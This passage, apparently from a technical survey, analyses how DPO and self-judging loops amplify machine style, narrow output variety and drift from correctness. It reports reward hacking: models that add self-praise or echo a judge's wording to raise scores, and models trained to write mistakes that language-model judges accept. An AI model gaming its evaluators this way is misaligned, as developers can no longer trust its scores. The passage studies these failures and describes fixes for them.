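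Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds an answer especially predictable. A panel of unrelated models should reduce self-preference and family effects, because each judge favours different answers. But a panel doesn't remove a preference that all its judges share, and a majority vote can strengthen it. If five judges each pick the machine text 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will pick it 94% of the time. Real judges tend to agree, so the increase is smaller, but a unanimous panel would still be weak evidence that the human text was worse.

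Correcting a preference that models share requires information from outside the models. A team could have people compare a sample of human and machine texts, estimate how much the judge overrates machine text, and subtract that amount from its scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a similar approach to estimate the bonus a judge gives its own answers. Each kind of text would need its own correction, because the gap between models and people in Laurito and colleagues' experiment was much wider for products than for films. Even a correction that was right on average would mostly reverse the judge's least certain verdicts, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

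## What training does to a model when human text is the rejected answer

A "rejected" label has the same effect on training whether the human text lost because of a fixed rule, a biased judge or its own faults. The label doesn't record why the text lost, so the model can only learn whatever separates the winning texts from the losing ones. If a model wrote every winner and a person wrote every loser, a short calculation gives the effect of training.

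### The reward that fits such labels

For a given prompt, let $p_m(y)$ be the probability that the model supplying the chosen answers writes the text $y$, and $p_h(y)$ the probability that a person does. Take any two texts, $a$ and $b$. A pair in which $a$ beats $b$ arises when the model wrote $a$ and the person wrote $b$, which happens with frequency $p_m(a)\,p_h(b)$. The opposite label arises with frequency $p_m(b)\,p_h(a)$. Among all pairs made up of these two texts, $a$ therefore wins a share of

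$$\frac{p_m(a)\,p_h(b)}{p_m(a)\,p_h(b)+p_m(b)\,p_h(a)}.$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability, $\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$, equals this share for every two texts. That requires

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_h(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

With DPO's implicit reward, this gives a special case of the formula from the first section:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{p_m(y)}{p_h(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

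*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves the general formula, which holds even if the labels don't reflect a consistent scale of quality.

If half of the texts come from the model and half from humans, $p_m/p_h$ is the odds that the model wrote a given text. The best-fitting reward therefore detects machine text. It rewards features that are more common in the model's text, even worthless ones, and gives no reward for valuable features that are equally common in both sources.

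Suppose a model uses a stock phrase in 60% of its answers, people use it in 40% of theirs, and the texts are otherwise alike. The model's own answers are chosen and the human ones are rejected. The odds of finding the phrase are 1.5 in a chosen answer and 2/3 in a rejected one, a ratio of 2.25. At $\beta=1$, one round of training multiplies the model's odds of using the phrase by that ratio, which raises its rate from 60% to 77%. A second round, with fresh answers from the new model, raises it to 94%. If the labels are reversed, as in SPIN, one round starting from 60% lowers the rate to 40%, the human rate.

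Each ideal round multiplies the gap in log-odds between the model and people by $1+1/\beta$, whereas SPIN multiplies it by $1-1/\beta$. A model that matched people exactly would not change, but any small difference would grow. At $\beta=1$, a model that used the phrase 41% of the time would use it 72% of the time after five rounds. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. At 0.1, a single ideal round would raise the model's use of the phrase from 60% to 99.98%.

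When there are more than two options, the one that gains most from training isn't necessarily the one the model produces most often. The table tracks three ways of opening a reply to a patient, with invented frequencies and $\beta=1$.

| Opening | People | Model at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 30% | 50% | 61% | 27% |
| Straight to the answer | 69% | 45% | 21% | 1% |
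| A statement that the writer is an AI | 1% | 5% | 18% | 72% |

The third opening becomes the most common because people almost never use it. Ideal training moves the model towards whatever most clearly marks a text as machine-written, which may be something the model rarely wrote before training.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to adjust every text separately, and training that continues until the loss can't fall any further. No real training run meets these conditions. The calculation also assumes that the model in training wrote the chosen answers. If a stronger model wrote them, the trained model can end up using the phrase more often than either the stronger model or people do. For example, if the phrase appears in 50% of the starting model's answers, 60% of the stronger model's and 40% of people's, one round of training at $\beta=1$ raises the trained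 model's rate to 69%.

The calculation assumes that the two texts in a pair are drawn independently. Tsai and Chen's pairs don't fit this assumption, because each chosen reply was a rewrite of the rejected one and kept most of its medical content.

### When a judge rejects only some of the human texts

When a judge labels the pairs, human text wins some of them, so training reinforces the stock phrase less. Suppose the model's text wins 80% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the phrase. If training can't separate the phrase from those reasons, it reinforces the phrase too, and one round raises its rate from 60% to 71%, compared with 77% when the model's text always wins. If the model's text wins only half the time, the rate stays at 60%.

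The reasons may also be visible in the text. If the judge favours complete answers and the model's are usually more complete, an ideal learner would attribute the preference entirely to completeness. The phrase would then stay at 60%, provided the model uses it equally often in complete and incomplete answers. With limited data, the result should lie in between. Pairs in which a complete human answer wins without the phrase are especially useful because they show that the judge wasn't favouring the phrase. A rule that always rejects human text produces no such pairs.

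### Where the lost probability goes

DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) investigated where that probability goes. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the probability of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and rephrasings of both. Nearly all of these responses became less likely during DPO.

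The tokens that the model ranked most likely gained probability instead. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position in a chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers themselves, from −130 to −90.

This *squeezing effect* follows from the way a model assigns probabilities. The model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose that, at some point in a human text, it gives one word 80%, a second word 15%, and the word the person actually wrote 5%. A training step that pushes the person's word down lowers that word's score and raises each other word's score in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 90%, 9% and 1%, so the second word becomes less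 likely even though it was not rejected.

Ren and Sutherland find that squeezing is strongest when the rejected text was already unlikely. Human references are usually unlikely under a chat model, so a pipeline that rejects them should be especially prone to squeezing. SPIN should be less prone, because it rejects answers the model has just written. Both predictions are inferences from their analysis, which used general preference datasets and didn't compare human text with machine text.

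Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, which raises the probability of the rejected ones. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model over the ordinary one 69% of the time, and Claude chose it 60% of the time. If the rejected answers were human references, the remedy would train the model to imitate human writing before DPO trained it away from that writing.

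### When the two answers are too similar

The lost probability can also go to unwanted answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

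Their simplest experiment trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two words' output vectors. Because "No" and "Never" both express negation, that shared component largely cancels out of the difference, and the vector for "Yes" can point in a similar direction to what remains.

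The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They could predict which pairs did the damage from a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_c,S_r\rangle-\lVert S_c\rVert^2,$$

where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and the rejected answer. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

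A lightly polished copy paired with its human original would probably score high, because it keeps most of the original's content and length. The 83-word eardrum reply and the doctor's 29-word reply would probably score low as a pair, because the sum for the shorter text is smaller. So the pairs that isolate style best, where a model rewrote a person's text almost sentence for sentence, may also be the riskiest to train on. Razin and colleagues didn't test such pairs, and a shift from one polished version to another could be harmless.

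*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect and traces it to the updates that come from rejected answers. *Rethinking DPO* proposes to limit those updates directly. In the loss, its authors replace the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture,

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x).$$

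The probability that the mixture gives a human text can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting probability, so pushing the model's own probability for that text towards zero soon does little to lower the loss. For a dataset with one pair, the chosen answer also provably keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its starting probability, as long as the loss falls at every step. Adding an SFT term is the more common fix, but at typical settings that term pulls on the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the model can move far from where it started.

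### Whether the rejected answer matters much

Pan and colleagues present evidence that training depends mostly on the chosen answers. If so, it would matter little whether the rejected ones came from people. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of those answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

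| Chosen and rejected answers | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best over worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best over second-best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Second-worst over worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst rejected answer with one almost as good as the chosen answer lowered scores by 1.3 and 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen answer with a poor one lowered them by 5.7 and 10.7. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reaches a similar view by separating the two halves of the DPO update. The chosen half accounts for most of the model's movement towards its final state. The rejected half may help the model generalise to new prompts, but its effect on win rates is unclear.

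These results don't show that rejecting human text is harmless, because Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were, not who wrote them. Replacing rejected human answers with machine answers of equal quality might barely change the win rate but greatly change the model's style. In the stock phrase example, rejecting human answers raises the phrase's use to 77%, while rejecting answers that contain it as often as the chosen ones leaves its use at 60%. AlpacaEval uses a model as its judge, so it would be poor at detecting a shift towards machine style.

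Another of their results points the other way once the labels are swapped. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\Big).$$

Pan and colleagues consider training in which the chosen answers are fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected answers. The pushes away from the model's own random samples average to zero, so the training reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. In their experiments, the two methods had almost the same win rates, 19.0% and 18.7% on one dataset and 37.6% and 35.8% on the other.

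When the chosen answers are fresh samples from the model and the rejected answers are a fixed set of human references, the average over the chosen answers vanishes, and the remaining term makes the human references less likely. To a first approximation, training becomes SFT in reverse, and the entire signal comes from the human text. Squeezing should also be worst in this case.

The cancellation fails if a judge picks the best of several samples or a different model writes the chosen answers, because the chosen answers then differ on average from what the model in training already produces. Pan and colleagues' finding about the quality of chosen answers applies to those pipelines, but not when a developer simply labels the model's ordinary answers as better than people's.

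### Detectors trained to prefer machine text

Researchers who build detectors of machine text have deliberately trained models this way. In *Imitate Before Detect*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect human text that a model had polished, which is harder to spot than text a model wrote from scratch. They collected 500 paragraphs published online before 2019, had GPT-3.5 polish each one, and labelled the polished version as chosen and the original as rejected.

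GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2021, was trained using the DPO loss without a prompt, for two passes at $\beta=0.05$. This took under four minutes on one graphics card. The trained model was then used to give each text a score, $d(x)$, which is the number of standard deviations by which the text's log-probability exceeds the average for versions in which the model redraws each token. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

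The table gives the AUROC for telling polished texts from human ones, averaged over news, stories and biomedical text.

| Training | Polished by GPT-3.5 | Polished by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 69% |
| SFT variant | 65% | 67% |
| DPO with the human original rejected | 94% | 89% |

Comparison with the human original made the detector much better, whereas the SFT variant made it worse. When the two texts share their content, the detector can learn from their difference in style. The rejected human text therefore mattered a great deal, unlike the quality of the rejected answers in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Five hundred pairs from GPT-3.5 were enough to teach the detector something close to a general machine style, which carried over to models that hadn't supplied any training text. On paragraphs polished by Qwen2, Llama 3, Mixtral and DeepSeek models, its average AUROC was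 95.5%, against 82.6% for the best untrained detector.

Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, used the same pairs and the same base model but removed the tie to the starting model. They argue that a detector has no need to remain a good language model. With $x_h$ for the human text and $x_m$ for the machine version, their loss sets a target for the score of each text,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|d(x_h)|+|\gamma-d(x_m)|\,\big],$$

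so human text should score 0 and machine text should score $\gamma$, which they set to 100. Raising $\gamma$ to 500 or 10,000 left the results unchanged. That makes sense if no text ever reaches the target, since the slope of the loss doesn't depend on how far away the target is.

On a new benchmark of human texts from ten collections and machine versions by 17 models, the DPO-trained detector's AUROC was 86% on newly generated text, 79% on polished text and 78% on rewritten text. The detector trained with the new loss reached 95%, 93% and 92%. Keeping the model close to its starting point, as DPO does, seems to limit how well it separates human from machine text. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because the new loss also optimises the detection score directly.

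Neither team measured what the trained model writes. A detector scores existing texts, and its score can improve even if training makes both human and machine text less likely, as long as human text drops more. Fu, Guo and Li write that their model can "forget its identity as a language model", so it may no longer produce usable text. GPT-Neo is also old and small, and had no prior chat training. The experiments do show that a model easily learns the difference between human and machine wording from such pairs. Tsai and Chen used about a hundred times as many pairs to teach empathy, and their model could have learned the same difference.

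Ordinary chat models carry a similar signal without any such training. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) detected machine-written text using the log of the ratio between the probabilities that a released chat model and its base model assign to a text. This is DPO's implicit reward, applied to all the training between the base model and the chat model. With a small Llama 3.2 model, the detector averaged 91.8 out of 100 over a range of tests, compared with 77.5 for the chat model's log-probability alone. With a small Gemma 2 model, it averaged only 77.1, slightly below the best alternative.

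Chat training therefore made machine text more likely relative to human text, at least in the Llama model. Rejected human references may not be the cause, since chat training usually includes SFT on model-written answers as well as preference pairs. Liu and colleagues also tested two recent reward models, which are built to rank answers. In most of the tests, these models did little better than chance at telling machine text from human text. This is consistent with the effect coming largely from imitating model-written answers, although the reward models had to score the texts without their prompts.

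### Loss of variety

Training that amplifies a model's habits should also make its answers more alike. In the best-known measurement of this similarity, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers' meanings using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, when asked to write one for a self-help page.

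A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs exceed 0.8 even when they give different ideas in response to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the main example from Jiang and colleagues, who had described metaphors about time as falling into two groups, rivers and weavers. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were spread over many images. Nobody has compared this concentration with a matched set of human metaphors.

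Jiang and colleagues measured finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training reduced the variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the stages because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each one. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

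| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both versions. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two other models, which may explain why SFT removed so much of its variety and left little for DPO to remove. The DPO figures don't isolate the effect of the method, because the two versions also used different preference pairs.

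The answers became more alike in meaning but not in vocabulary. On story prompts, the distance in meaning between the Think version's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would have seen an improvement. Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, since base models produce many different ones. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. A judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

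Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't by themselves restore the variety. Their main test was to stop the Think version from reasoning before it answered, which made almost no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured variety, so some alternatives survive training and users can still reach them.

None of this measures the effect of rejecting human text. Olmo 3's preference pairs mostly compare a large model's answers with a small one's, and raters' typicality bias can narrow a model's range of answers even when people supply the labels. A study of human references would need to run the same training twice, once with human texts as the rejected answers and once with machine texts of similar quality. It would also need to measure more than variety, because in the table of openings, one round leaves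 the three openings slightly more evenly spread by standard measures, while the one people use most falls from 45% of the model's answers to 21%.

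## Whether repeated rounds drift from human judgement and from the truth

Developers usually run more than one round of preference training. When the trained model writes the next batch of answers, and perhaps judges them too, a small fault in the labels can grow from round to round. *Drift in style* means the answers move away from the way people write. *Drift in agreement* means the judge's rankings move away from people's rankings. *Drift in correctness* means the judge rates the answers more highly while their accuracy stays the same or falls.

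Any of these can happen without the others. If a model began opening every reply about a damaged eardrum with sympathy, its style would have drifted, but patients might like the replies and the medical advice might stay sound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study in which nine models revised literary translations. The revisions improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, and they made the text read more like the revising model's own writing.

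### A hidden check on school mathematics

Drift in correctness is easiest to measure where a program can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran two rounds of a small self-rewarding loop on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. A program compared every final answer with the correct one, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

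On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and making it give the final answer before the working. When it can reason first, the same model solves about 93% of these problems. The experiment therefore shows how self-judging affects a model that still makes many mistakes, not how well such a model does school mathematics. The gap between approval and accuracy was already 51 points before training, and self-play added another 23.

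Zhou had the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training to find out whether the answers had changed or only the judge. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, so padding can't explain why they were accepted.

In a control run, the exact-match check, rather than the judge, chose the pairs. The gap between approval and accuracy then changed by less than a point, so the judge's labels caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only three points. The model learned little in so short a time even from perfect labels, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence against the judge.

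### How large the gap can get

Write $a$ for the model's accuracy, $f$ for the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ for the share of right answers it rejects. The gap between approval and accuracy is then

$$(1-a)\,f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a.$$

Approval can't exceed 100%, which limits how far it can rise above accuracy. A model that gets 20% of its answers right can have a gap of at most 80 points, and Zhou's reached 74. When the model could reason in writing and started at 84% accuracy, the largest possible gap was 16 points and the measured one was 9. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89%, approval stayed slightly below accuracy.

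A small gap of this kind means that the model makes few mistakes, but the judge may still miss many of them. In the run that started at 84%, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. For any model, the risk is therefore greatest on tasks at the limit of its ability.

The same effect appears on programming problems, without any suppression of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, its approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When it picked its favourite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, though the programs it picked passed the tests only slightly more often (29% against 27%). The model was not trained during this experiment, so selection alone is enough to collect wrong programs that the model approves.

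### Panels of judges

A different judge might catch errors that the model misses when it judges its own answers. The table shows the share of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after one of the self-play runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

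Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen took no part in the training, yet all three accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. Zhou calls this a shared blind spot. The judges did all change in the same direction, but most of the panel's failure comes from how many wrong answers each judge accepted individually. If their errors had been independent, the three would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training. They actually accepted 55%, so shared errors account for only eight percentage points.

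Using the panel as the training judge made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to write mistakes that look right to language models in general. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, approval rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two, so the drift is common but does not always occur.

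### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's fix requires the judge to write down its own answer first and accept the candidate only if the two match. With the candidate visible, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of roughly 90 wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2%, or about one answer, when it had to write its own answer first. When Zhou hid the candidate altogether, the judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones on the full test set.

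A wrong answer can pass this test only if the judge makes the same mistake. A judge that works independently and solves 93% of the problems should therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers. An acceptance rate of 71.9% means that the shown answer has influenced the judge.

Zhou concludes that committing to an answer first explains the difference. The judge may also have needed more space to work through the problems. The ordinary prompt already told it to solve the problem independently, but limited its reply to 256 tokens and required the score first. The judge that committed first got 97% of the answers right, while the same model got about 30% right in the short answer format, so it must have worked the problems out more fully. Both explanations support having the judge solve the problem before it scores anyone else's solution.

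The repair also prevented the drift when Zhou used it to choose the training pairs. With the candidate hidden, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, and accuracy again stayed flat.

Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems, it cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. If a judge can solve nearly every problem, a developer could train the model directly on the judge's solutions.

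### Known answers and checked questions

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used the same school problems and a model from the same family, but let the model write out its reasoning. The reward for each solution was the log-probability that the same model gave to "Yes" when prompted with "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as fast as when the reward was based on the true answers. Self-judging probably brought out a skill the model already had.

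They then kept training far beyond that point, and the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was "the only logical conclusion", or repeatedly restated the final answer. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Zhou's bound limits the gap to ten points at 90% accuracy. That limit rises as accuracy falls, and here training itself destroyed the accuracy.

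Rentschler and Roberts found that accuracy remained stable over the long run when the evaluator saw the correct answer on a fixed 10% of the prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that these prompts anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may also help. Once the model has learned to get a "Yes" almost every time, two solutions to an unchecked prompt might get "Yes" probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, and their rewards would differ by 0.009. On a checked prompt, a right answer might get 99% and a wrong one 1%, a difference of 4.6, or about 500 times as large. A rare check can therefore outweigh many unchecked prompts. Scaling the rewards to the same spread on every prompt would remove this advantage, so 1% may not be enough in other setups.

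Outside information can also enter through the questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had one model invent short Python programs and predict what they print. In some runs, the reward for a prediction was the share of 16 attempts that agreed with it. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. With the filter, rewarding agreement alone raised accuracy from 14% to 67%, close to the 71% reached by rewarding matches with the true output. Without the filter, the attempts soon agreed almost perfectly and were nearly all wrong. Even a reward based on the true output failed without the filter, because the training set filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run.

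Their results also suggest that a widening gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems is an early sign of trouble. This gap grew from 16 to 44 points when the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, but accuracy on the test problems held up until the filter let through far more.

### Self-praise

In open-ended work, a model can earn a judge's approval by praising its own answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that predicts what a terminal, website or phone will show after an AI agent takes an action. During training, a model judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factuality and realism. The model learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, without predicting any better.

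In response, the developers used a program to mark predictions right or wrong for part of the data, and mixed the judge's scores with these checks at a ratio of nine to one. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the true output was fully determined. They also gave the judge only the prediction, so that praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the score.

The damage from one bias is hard to measure when a judge has many, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored Qwen3-4B's answers normally, while a second added a bonus whenever it found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight combinations of task and bias, the total reward kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell.

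On health questions, training with the normal judge alone raised the model's score on the HealthBench benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, below where it began. The bonus was large and artificial, so the figures don't show how much harm an ordinary judge would do.

When the team trained on instruction-following, the self-praising model's score on a strict test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7. This decline did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares the answers. The self-praising model scored 10.5 there, above both the original model (10.3) and the one trained without the bonus (8.5), so a developer who relied on that score would have chosen the damaged model.

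The model also began to exploit favoured words after about 116 training steps, much sooner than self-praise, which took about 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a harmless-looking habit along with the good answers it accompanies. If so, polish and thoroughness are among the easiest features for a model to overdo, because they often accompany good answers.

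Testing only how well a model ranks answers can miss a complete breakdown in what it writes. In *ECHO* (2026), a Llama 2 model trained on ranked lists put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost everything it wrote had become the non-word "textt" repeated. Fourteen of the 17 models in that study broke down in this way. The breakdown happened in a single long run, so a developer has to read the model's writing during each round as well as between rounds.

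### Retraining on text that nobody selects

A model can also drift without any judge, by learning from its own text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this *model collapse*. The model first loses the rare parts of the original text, and later produces a narrow range of text that hardly resembles the original. In the simplest case, chance alone causes this. Suppose a phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, and each round uses 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, and a model that learns perfectly from those answers will never write it again.

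Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then over several generations on its own continuations of them. Its predictions of the original articles got worse, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), language models that go through such loops stay fluent while losing factual accuracy, so fluent text is no evidence that the content has survived.

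In that experiment, each generation's text replaced most or all of the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether accumulating data instead would make a difference. They trained small language models on short stories, had each model write a new set, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. Replacing raised the error with every round, while accumulating kept it level or lowered it. The models still got worse with a larger set made up entirely of new stories, so the original data mattered, not just the quantity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data came from models, as it did with UltraChat in the SPIN experiments.

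Their mathematical model, a chain of linear regressions, explains the difference. When new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, because its errors are diluted by all the earlier data. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ is less than 1.65, the total stays below 1.65 times the error added in the first round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when the error is bounded, a model trained on the growing mixture can do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

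Fresh human text in every round does more than limit the damage. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers ideal training on a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ comes from the current model and the rest from people. If $P_t$ is the model's distribution after round $t$ and $P^*$ is the human one, then

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*).$$

With 10% human text, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old model text, this protects against sudden collapse, but it preserves old faults and makes recovery far slower. When 10% of the added text is human, the gap after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$, so a tenfold reduction would take about ten billion rounds.

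### When somebody selects the outputs

Preference training adds a step that these results leave out, because somebody chooses which outputs to learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a model produces $K$ candidates, a selector picks one with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the next model imitates the picks. With very many candidates, one ideal round gives

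$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)},$$

where $r$ is the selector's reward. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as RLHF from the original model with $\beta=1/t$. Ten gentle rounds therefore act like one round with a weak penalty for leaving the starting model.

Their main result holds for any $K$ of two or more, provided that the reward has a maximum $r_*$ which the original model can reach or come close to:

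$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r}\big]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The average reward rises as long as outputs differ in reward, until it reaches the maximum and the model produces only its top-scoring kind of text. If people select the outputs, the model narrows to whatever they like most, rather than drifting from their judgement. With a model judge, the loop maximises the scores that judge gives. In both cases, training favours truth only as far as the selector rewards it.

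Selection also prevents human text from fully correcting drift. Suppose people use a bulleted list in 40% of their answers, and the selector's preference doubles the odds of a list in each round. With no human text, the share of answers with lists approaches 100%. If every round includes 10% human text, the share settles at 89%, and with 50% human text it settles at 56%. Without selection, either amount would bring the share back to 40%.

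Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the human data, but their proof requires selected model text to make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per prompt. With four candidates, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, more than three-quarters of the data would have to be human. The model might stay close to the human data under weaker conditions, but the proof doesn't cover them.

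The experiments used small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the selector favoured aeroplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. When it favoured any picture that a classifier could label confidently, some kinds of picture still became much more common than others, although the reward did not specify any kind. A mixture that was two-thirds real pictures kept the kinds roughly balanced and still raised the reward.

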